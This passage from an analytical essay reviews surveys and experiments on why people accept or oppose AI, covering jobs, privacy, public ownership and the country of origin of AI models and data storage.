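Ehret then estimated how people would react to algorithms that combined several features. One passed on data without consent, discriminated, traded off humans against money and was impossible to understand. Even when it created jobs and threatened none, no country's respondents were less likely than average to ban it, and Germans were clearly more likely to. An algorithm with none of these faults did much better. When it threatened jobs and created none, Germans were less likely than average to ban it, and people in the other four countries were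 about as likely as average.

Favorable effects on jobs were therefore not enough to make up for an algorithm's bad behavior. In India and China, respondents were less likely than average to ban a well-behaved algorithm only if it also created jobs and carried little risk of unemployment.

Whether these results count against the rollout view depends on whether privacy is treated as part of the rollout. A company decides whether to ask for consent before it passes on data, and a law can make it ask, so consent is one of the terms on which people get AI. Consent and jobs together add up to 50 points in Germany, compared with 17 for discrimination. Discrimination is harder to classify, because a system can discriminate without anyone intending it, but a company still chooses whether to test for it. The experiment therefore counts against the narrow claim that people mind only about jobs and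 income, but it is compatible with the broader claim that they mind how companies deploy AI.

The results also bear on people who expect their country to gain while they lose, because the experiment tied the risk of unemployment to people like the respondent and the new jobs to society in general. Ehret concludes that the benefits outweigh the push to prohibit, but the sum of the two effects varies by country. Respondents were two points more likely to ban an algorithm with both features in Germany and Chile, equally likely in India, three points less likely in the UK and six points less likely in China. All of these differences are small enough to be chance, so the safest conclusion is that new jobs for others roughly offset the threat to one's own.

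### What the experiment can't show

Respondents had to ban one algorithm in every pair, so people in every country banned half of what they saw, and these choices can't show whether Germans are more hostile to AI than the Chinese. Respondents also rated their approval of each algorithm on a seven-point scale. The same features raised and lowered those ratings, so the forced choice didn't create the effects. But Ehret used the ratings only to check the effects, not to compare countries' overall approval of AI.

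The samples averaged fewer than 190 people per country, and everyone had volunteered for an online panel or a site that pays for small tasks. The Indian respondents were mostly young, educated men, and there is no information on the age or sex of the Chinese respondents. With so few people, the eight-point difference between Germany and China on unemployment may be due to chance, though the 13-point difference on data collection is much less likely to be.

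None of the respondents were American, and the experiment took place three years before ChatGPT was released. Respondents were also told as a fact that an algorithm would create jobs. People may not believe a company that promises this, in which case the promise might have a much smaller effect than the 7 to 14 points in the table.

### What half an hour with ChatGPT changed

Another experiment, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated document. The tasks and the questions that followed took about 28 minutes. The researchers encouraged a random 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

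The researchers expected people who had used ChatGPT to be more worried about their jobs, more negative about AI and more supportive of government help, reasoning that people who see a threat to their income want insurance against it. Only the last prediction was correct. Those who had used ChatGPT were no more afraid that technology, or a colleague who was better with it, would replace them. They were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. Yet they gave more support to progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

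Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who find AI useful expect to benefit from it but realize that others may not, and want the state to help those who lose through no fault of their own. The explanation is plausible, but they had not registered it in advance, unlike the predictions that failed. Reading ChatGPT's answers might also have shifted some people's politics directly.

Whatever the explanation, people who wanted the gains shared also tended to like AI more. A pollster who finds that most people want to tax AI companies and support displaced workers therefore can't assume that those people are hostile to the technology, since some of them may be its keenest users.

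The experiment also improved people's opinion of AI without changing who owned it, who profited or who might lose a job. That is hard to reconcile with the rollout view, and also with the technology view, because people liked the system better after seeing up close what it could do. But the participants already had accounts and were paid double the usual rate to take part. No manager had imposed the tool on them or was waiting to see whether it made them unnecessary. The experiment is weak evidence of how Ruth, the claims handler in Ohio, would react to a system her employer had bought to replace her colleagues, or of whether the effect lasted until the following week.

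### Whether people want compensation or a slower pace

If people are hostile to AI because it may take their income, warning them about automation should make them want compensation. Haslberger and colleagues summarize two research projects that tested this before generative AI became common. Gallego and colleagues (2022) found that telling people about the risks of new technology did not increase their support for policies that compensate those who lose out, but did increase their support for slowing technological change. In a series of studies, Baobao Zhang (2022) found that people who read about automation changed their estimates of the risk but not their views on policy.

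These results suggest that people would rather keep their jobs than be paid for losing them, which fits the first half of the rollout view but not the second. Compensation won't satisfy someone who values the work itself or the status it brings. Wanting to slow the technology down also fits the view that people dislike it, though a worker who needs ten more years to reach retirement would want a slower pace too.

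Studies that compare workers find more support for compensation. Most of the studies that Haslberger and colleagues reviewed found that people whose jobs are at greater risk from technology are more in favor of benefits and redistribution. Only a handful found them more in favor of retraining, and others found no difference or less support. So retraining, which economists tend to recommend, may be the remedy that threatened workers want least. However, people whose jobs are at risk often earn less, which is a reason to favor redistribution whether or not technology threatens their jobs.

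Warnings are also a weak test. Reading a paragraph about automation often doesn't change people's behavior, even where living through automation does. Warnings show what people ask for when they are frightened, whereas the rollout view is about whether they would stop objecting to AI once they got what they asked for.

A direct test would have to vary what workers are offered. Researchers could tell one random group that Ruth's insurer will bring in AI and dismiss 50 people, a second that it will dismiss them with two years' pay, a third that it will retrain them for other jobs in the company, and a fourth that it will keep everyone and pay staff a fifth of the savings. Each group would say whether the insurer should go ahead or do without AI altogether, and then answer Pew's question about concern and excitement. If the second group were no more favorable than the first, money would not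 make up for a lost job. If the fourth group approved of the plan but was as concerned about AI in general as the first, good terms would make a particular project acceptable without reducing the concern that polls measure.

The last result seems quite likely. People might accept a fair employer but still expect other employers to behave badly, in which case no single company could do much about public opinion. Running the same experiment in China would show whether the offers work equally well there, as Ehret's evidence about jobs suggests they might.

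### Offering people a public AI assistant

An American experiment comes closer to testing people's views on who should own AI. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2025) registered a plan to have roughly 5,000 adults choose between AI assistants that differ in provider, performance, conditions of access and monthly fee. Half would see only assistants from private companies, while the rest would also see one from the public sector. Each person would make ten choices and could always answer "None". Lee and Yang planned to collect the answers between January and April 2026, but they don't appear to have published any results.

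The "None" option makes this a better test of hostility to AI than Ehret's. Suppose people choose "None" 30% of the time when every assistant is private and 24% of the time when a public one is available. The public assistant would have attracted people who preferred no AI to a company's AI, as the rollout view predicts. With about 2,500 people in each half, chance would account for less than three points of that difference. If "None" stayed at 30% and the public assistant drew people only from the private ones, the result would show that people care who supplies AI, but not that a public option makes them less opposed to it.

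Some of that six-point difference might come from having more options, since an additional private assistant could also win people over. The comparison is only fair if both groups see the same number of options. A free public assistant could also attract people who have no objection to companies but don't want to pay.

The larger problem is that Lee and Yang planned to offer the choices only to people who had used an AI assistant or were interested in one, which would leave out many of the people whose hostility needs explaining. The experiment could show whether public ownership makes users and curious people more willing to use AI, but not whether it reassures people who want nothing to do with it. Americans are also at least as doubtful about the government's handling of AI as about the companies', so public ownership may not appeal to them much.

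*Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) reports that the South Korean government plans to give every resident free, unlimited use of a chatbot before the end of 2026, along with an AI agent for public services. Both will run on Korean models. Haggard writes that no other country has attempted anything close.

The plan gives people access to AI but not a share of the profits. A free chatbot doesn't replace a lost salary, and Park reports that fear of being replaced is strong among young South Korean office workers in finance and IT. Haggard also points out that the country has yet to build the capacity to judge how such systems affect hiring, credit and public services. If the share of South Koreans who expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor falls well below 54% in the next few years, free access may be part of the reason. Any effect on hostility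 would be harder to detect because so few South Koreans are hostile to begin with. Everyone also gets the chatbot at once, so researchers will have no comparison group within the country. They could have learned far more from a staggered launch, with some provinces chosen at random to go first.

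## Whether people judge AI by the country that makes it

South Korea's free chatbot will run on Korean models, and some people there may value that as much as not having to pay. Only the national-circumstances view predicts that people will prefer their own country's AI even when a foreign product does the same things on the same terms.

A country-of-origin effect is the change in how people judge a product when only its stated nationality changes. It could have several causes. People may expect foreign companies to offer worse terms, such as weaker privacy protection. They may fear that a foreign government will use the product to spy on or manipulate them. Or they may favor domestic products out of loyalty to their country.

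The chatbots Americans know best are American, so foreign ownership can't explain why Americans are so wary of AI. But comparing how people judge AI made in different countries can show how much their opinions depend on something other than what the AI does and who profits from it.

### Which countries' AI people trust

People trusted AI models from their own country most in Public First's June 2026 poll, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The poll covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, which GZERO Media lists as eight advanced economies, including the United States, Canada, Germany and Japan, and seven emerging ones, including India, Brazil and Nigeria. Public First did not poll anyone in China.

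*China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports the ranking of countries by net trust, which is the share of people who trust a country's models minus the share who distrust them. Japan came first with +22, the United States was second with +16, and China was tenth with −8. Opinion on China was sharply divided, with many people strongly trusting its models and many strongly distrusting them. Net trust does not show this division, because a country that 40% of people trust and 48% distrust would score −8, the same as one that 5% trust and 13% distrust.

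Japan's first place probably reflects people's opinion of the country rather than of its AI products. None of the best-known chatbots is Japanese, so few people outside Japan can have used Japanese AI or experienced the terms on which companies supply it. The Lowy Institute's *Trust in global powers*, an older survey of Australians that did not mention AI, had a similar result. It found that 87% trusted Japan to act responsibly in the world, the highest share for any foreign country on its list, while 17% trusted China.

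In 11 of the 15 countries surveyed, respondents rated China ahead of the United States on AI capability and innovation. Only those in the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam put the United States ahead (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). The Next Web writes that a "clear majority" chose China in each of the 11 countries, but Chen gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40 per cent", which may be less than half.

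Many Americans probably have no settled opinion on which country is ahead in AI and react to how a pollster words the question. In Public First's poll, 51% of Americans thought the United States was ahead and 24% thought China was. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults that same month, found almost the reverse, with 12% naming the United States and 36% naming China. Pew also let people answer that the two were equally advanced or that they weren't sure, and 51% chose one of those. The extra options could explain why fewer people named the United States, but not why more named China.

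Respondents to the poll rated China higher on ability and the United States higher on trust. Futurism treats the poll as a clue to which country's AI strategy is pulling ahead. In its account, Silicon Valley's powerful corporations develop AI in ways that harm the public, while China combines intense competition with "people-centric AI regulation". The trust ratings suggest that respondents around the world don't share this opinion, because people who preferred China's way of deploying AI should have rated its models well on trust too. The poll is therefore not strong evidence for the rollout view.

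Believing that their country is ahead hasn't made Americans like AI either. Dahlkamp reports that 31% of Americans in the poll expected AI to make society better, down from 39% in 2024, and 40% expected it to make society worse, up from 34%.

### Whether people prefer home companies in general

People also prefer their own country's companies when the question isn't about AI. Edelman (2026) asked people how much they trusted global companies based in particular countries to do what is right. The table compares respondents' trust in companies from their own country with their average trust in companies from the other countries listed.

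| Respondents in | Trust own country's companies | Trust foreign companies | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 75% | 44% | 31 |
| Germany | 63% | 34% | 29 |
| Japan | 58% | 29% | 29 |
| UK | 68% | 43% | 25 |
| China | 90% | 73% | 17 |
| United States | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| Mexico | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| Brazil | 60% | 53% | 7 |

The difference between trust in domestic and foreign companies is nearly the same in China and the United States. People in China were 30 points more likely than Americans to trust their own country's companies, but they were also 29 points more likely to trust foreign ones. Loyalty to domestic companies would therefore account for only about one point of the 30-point gap. The rest could reflect good experiences with companies in general, or a habit of giving favorable answers. These figures cover all kinds of companies, and loyalty may matter more for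 AI, which both governments treat as a contest between nations.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that people who depend on American imports are more positive about AI than Americans are, the opposite of what a strong preference for home products should produce. Net trust averages about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia, and nearly all the distrust is in rich English-speaking countries. In Japan, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of users in a year, and trust in them rose as well. Japanese people prefer their own companies by a wide margin, but many evidently took up American chatbots anyway.

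### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Trust in foreign governments to regulate AI seems to depend heavily on what people think of those governments. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues asked whether people trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively.

| Regulator | Median who trust it | Median who don't |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
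| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU's lead could support the rollout view, because the EU has the strictest AI law of the three. Support from its members doesn't explain the lead, since a median of 48% still trusted it in the countries outside the EU. But people's answers followed their general opinion of each power. In Poland, 61% of people with a favorable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. In Turkey, the figures were 57% and 12% for the United States, and 55% and 21% for China.

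The political divide in Australia is even harder to explain by the quality of regulation. On the right, 53% of Australians trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left. Both groups were judging the same rules, and probably few people in either group could have described them. The simplest explanation is that their answers reflected their opinion of the American government.

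People's general attitude to AI also affects whether they trust other countries to regulate it, as it does with trust in their own governments. In Mexico, 56% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned. In Brazil, the figures for trust in the United States were 58% and 30%.

In Pew's 2026 survey, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or the EU, according to The News International. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. The 43% for China can't be compared directly with the previous year's 27%, which covers 25 countries, many of them rich.

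Moira Fagan of Pew thinks China's recent gains in popularity in many middle-income countries probably contributed to these results. Schulman, Silver and colleagues found in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) that people in most of 36 countries viewed China more favorably than the United States. In Pakistan, 84% called China a reliable partner to their country, and 36% said the same of the United States. Pakistanis therefore had reasons to trust China that were unrelated to how it regulates AI.

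The change in Canada was especially quick. In 2023, 57% of Canadians viewed the United States favorably and 14% viewed China favorably. By 2026 the figures were 33% and 44%. Canada was also one of the American allies where people told Public First that China was ahead in AI. People in Japan and India put the United States ahead, and those are two of only six countries where Schulman and colleagues found that people viewed the United States more favorably than China. Even opinions about which country has the better technology may partly reflect which country people like.

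### Whether the label alone changes trust

Polls can't separate a model's country of origin from its price, quality or privacy rules, but an experiment can keep those the same. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) described a new language model to 403 American adults, calling it either DiscoveryAI, developed by an American company, or ZhengheAI, developed by a Chinese one. The rest of the description was the same. Participants rated their trust in the model, then debated government surveillance or social media with it for three rounds. The model was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against each participant's opinion.

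The Chinese label had no detectable effect on how competent people thought the model was, but it lowered what the researchers call human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations. This kind of trust covers whether the model seems honest and concerned for its users. An average participant who saw the American label gave a higher trust rating than about 60% of those who saw the Chinese label, compared with 50% if the label had had no effect.

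The lower trust did not make people harder to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved about ten points toward the position the chatbot argued for, and the label had no detectable effect on how far they moved. The evidence that the label made no difference was weaker in the debates about surveillance than in those about social media, and the sample was too small to rule out slight differences. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't recall the model's name or nationality, so the effect on trust may be smaller in daily life, where many users never learn who made a product.

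Both descriptions mentioned a research and technology company, so this experiment provides some evidence that nationality matters apart from the business model. Participants may still have assumed that a Chinese company would handle their data differently or take orders from its government. The experiment also didn't measure whether they wanted to use AI at all, so it can't show whether a Chinese label makes people more hostile to AI in general.

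Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* reports a smaller American study, a pilot with 199 people ahead of planned surveys of 2,200 people each in the United States and China. Participants read about a technology, such as an AI system, that was either among the most advanced of its kind or of average sophistication, and whose owner was domestic, a friendly country or a competitor. They then said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use.

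| Owner | Average technology | Advanced technology |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Friendly country | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Competitor | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Higher scores mean more support for encouraging use. Averaged over the two levels of sophistication, support fell by 0.45 when the technology came from a friendly country instead of the participants' own, and by another 0.30 when it came from a competitor. More of the drop came from the technology being foreign than from its owner being a rival. This suggests that security fears only partly explain the preference, unless Americans also have such fears about friendly countries.

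The pilot is too small to support much more than that. It had only about 33 people for each combination, so chance could move the difference between any two combinations by about half a point. Zhang and Zu's regression also gives a negative effect for friendly countries relative to competitors, the opposite of the averages in the table. They probably reversed the label, because an effect of −0.30 for competitors would match the table. Foreign technologies had less support when they were advanced, which might reflect worries about security, but sophistication had almost no overall effect in the regression.

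Another problem is the wording of one version, "the technology is owned by a foreign country", which could suggest that the owner is a foreign government rather than a private foreign company. Someone who objects to any government owning AI would then give it a lower score, whatever the country. The planned surveys could avoid this by naming the same kind of owner in every version.

Edmund Cheng's *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* comes closest to separating loyalty to one's own country from fear or dislike of a rival. One of its three studies attributes the same model to the respondents' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. If people rated the model 7, 4 and 6 under those labels, the domestic version's one-point lead over the open-source version would suggest loyalty, and the rival version's two-point deficit would suggest fear or dislike of the rival. But an open-source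 label also implies that the model is free to use and that no company controls it, so a preference for it could also support the view that people object to how AI is sold and deployed.

The other two studies cover social media and reactions to threats. In posts about a domestic hardware company under sanctions, people told a story of technological victimhood, which they then applied to a foreign AI system. They described a domestic AI system in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. In a survey experiment, messages about a foreign technological threat significantly reduced positive feelings toward the foreign AI. According to the abstract, people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it which matters more.

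### Fear of a government and loyalty to a country

Chinese users of both countries' products show a similar division between competence and warmth. For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in China between February and April 2025 who had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. Respondents rated the Chinese model DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on cognitive trust, the belief that a system is capable and reliable, and affective trust, the feeling that it understands and supports the user.

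DeepSeek scored slightly higher on cognitive trust (3.58 to 3.50, or 0.13 standard deviations) and had a larger lead on affective trust (3.44 to 3.18, or 0.38 standard deviations). Most of the lead on affective trust came from people who trusted the government's handling of AI.

| Trust in the government's handling of AI | Affective trust in DeepSeek | Affective trust in ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
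| Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

Huang and colleagues argue that people extend their trust in the state to the country's technology. That may be right, but this was a survey, not an experiment, and DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ in much more than nationality. DeepSeek may handle Chinese idioms better, and people in mainland China usually need technical workarounds to reach ChatGPT. Someone who trusts the government may also have less reason to learn them. The sample included many students and left out everyone who used only Chinese products, so it probably understates the preference for Chinese AI among the public.

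Interviews in Shanghai, described in Melbourne Asia Review, give a better idea of people's reasons. A high school teacher chose the Chinese chatbot Doubao out of loyalty. She said it felt "like supporting our own team" and that she would be proud of Chinese AI even if it performed no better. An office worker was concerned about legal protection, which is part of how AI is deployed. She preferred to keep her data in China because she could defend her rights there, whereas she wouldn't know whom to call if it leaked abroad.

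A graduate student used DeepSeek for most things because she feared that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But she used ChatGPT to complain about her university, so that the Chinese government wouldn't learn what she had said. Her choice depended on which government could harm her, not on her loyalty to China. A lawyer trusted ChatGPT more on political subjects because Chinese models gave him "template-like" answers about the government's shortcomings.

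Security fears can therefore lead people to choose either a foreign product or a domestic one. Someone motivated only by national loyalty should prefer the domestic product for every task, while someone who fears surveillance should prefer whichever product is out of reach of the government she is worried about. Twenty interviews are too few to show how many people are like the student, but researchers could survey people about which chatbot they would use for several tasks, including politically sensitive ones.

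Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, estimate how much the location of stored data affects people's willingness to use an AI app. In April 2024 they described an imaginary app called Smart-Scan to 890 Americans and 844 Europeans. The app would read people's email to help them write better messages. The researchers randomly varied whether it stored the data in the EU, the United States or Hong Kong. They also varied how much participants read about the privacy risks and whether the app was on by default, but neither clearly changed people's willingness to use it.

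People were 8 to 11 percentage points more willing to use the app if it stored the data in the EU instead of Hong Kong. Storing the data in a participant's home jurisdiction added another 4 to 6 points. One version of the analysis puts the advantages over Hong Kong at 4.1 points for the United States, 8.2 for the EU and 6.3 for home, which together give these estimates:

| Data stored in | Americans | Europeans |
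|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 4.1 + 6.3 = 10.4 | 4.1 |
| European Union | 8.2 | 8.2 + 6.3 = 14.5 |

Americans were only about two points more willing to store their data at home than in the EU, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By these estimates, avoiding Hong Kong mattered much more to them than staying in the United States. The figures are based on the assumption that Americans and Europeans prefer storing data at home equally strongly. When Brandimarte and colleagues dropped that assumption, only the Americans showed a clear home preference, so 14.5 may be too high for Europeans.

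Brandimarte and colleagues attribute the EU's advantage to its stronger privacy law. If so, the result supports a broad version of the rollout view, because data rules are among the terms on which people get AI. But Hong Kong differs from the EU in more than its privacy law, and some participants may have been avoiding the Chinese government. In a follow-up, making the legal protections more prominent didn't change the results. People may already have known about the protections, or they may have been reacting to the name of the place.

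The experiment didn't identify the app's developer, so it didn't measure a country-of-origin effect. But its results suggest how much of such an effect could come from assumptions about where data is stored. If Ruth, the claims handler in Ohio, assumes that a Chinese program will store customers' emails in Hong Kong, that assumption alone might make her about ten points less willing to use it.

### Why people use AI from countries they distrust

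People often use foreign AI despite their doubts about it. In Public First's poll, 19% of people outside the United States distrusted American models, but most people who distrusted them still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than three-quarters of all respondents said it was important to keep their data inside their own country, though many of them were probably sending it abroad whenever they used a chatbot.

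Some American companies also build on Chinese open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap.

Some members of Congress consider Chinese AI a security risk. In 2025 they introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill to keep it out of federal agencies. Companies that use Chinese models evidently think the savings are worth the risk, or that the risk is small. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send data to China, which removes the most obvious concern. But the company still has to trust that the developer hasn't built in hidden weaknesses or political bias.

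These companies' choices are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because managers made them and customers may not know about them. Someone who books a room through Airbnb doesn't usually see which country the website's AI model comes from. The managers also get the savings, while customers may bear part of the risk. If a company told its customers that it used a Chinese model and few of them left, that would be better evidence that people don't mind Chinese AI.

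Use by individuals is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily mean they approve. A German who distrusts American companies may use ChatGPT because her colleagues do or because she knows of no German product as good. Her distrust could still lead her to switch if a comparable European model became available, or to vote for rules on foreign AI while she continues to use ChatGPT.

### Which explanation fits best

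The way AI is sold and deployed explains only part of why people care where it comes from. There is fairly good evidence that they care about the rules on data, but none of the studies shows that they prefer one country's AI because its companies share more of the profits or protect more jobs. Japan's high ranking and the political divide in Australia suggest that people mostly rely on their opinion of the country, which they know much more about than its AI industry.

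Loyalty probably explains why people put their own country's models first, since they also prefer its other companies. But it can't explain why people outside Japan and China trust Japanese models so much more than Chinese ones. Distrust of the Chinese government is a more likely reason. It fits the experiment in the United States, where a Chinese label made a model seem less well-meaning but no less competent. In much of Asia and Africa, people think better of China, and this distrust is weaker or absent.

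Researchers could separate these explanations with a conjoint experiment that varies a program's nationality, where its data is stored and whether staff share the savings. Ruth might compare an American program that sends data to its developer with a Chinese one that runs entirely on her insurer's computers, with no outside connection. If the Chinese label no longer mattered to her once the program was sealed off, her objection would have been about security. If it still lowered her opinion just as much, loyalty or a dislike of China would be more likely. If she chose whichever program paid staff a share of the savings, nationality would have mattered less to her than the terms.
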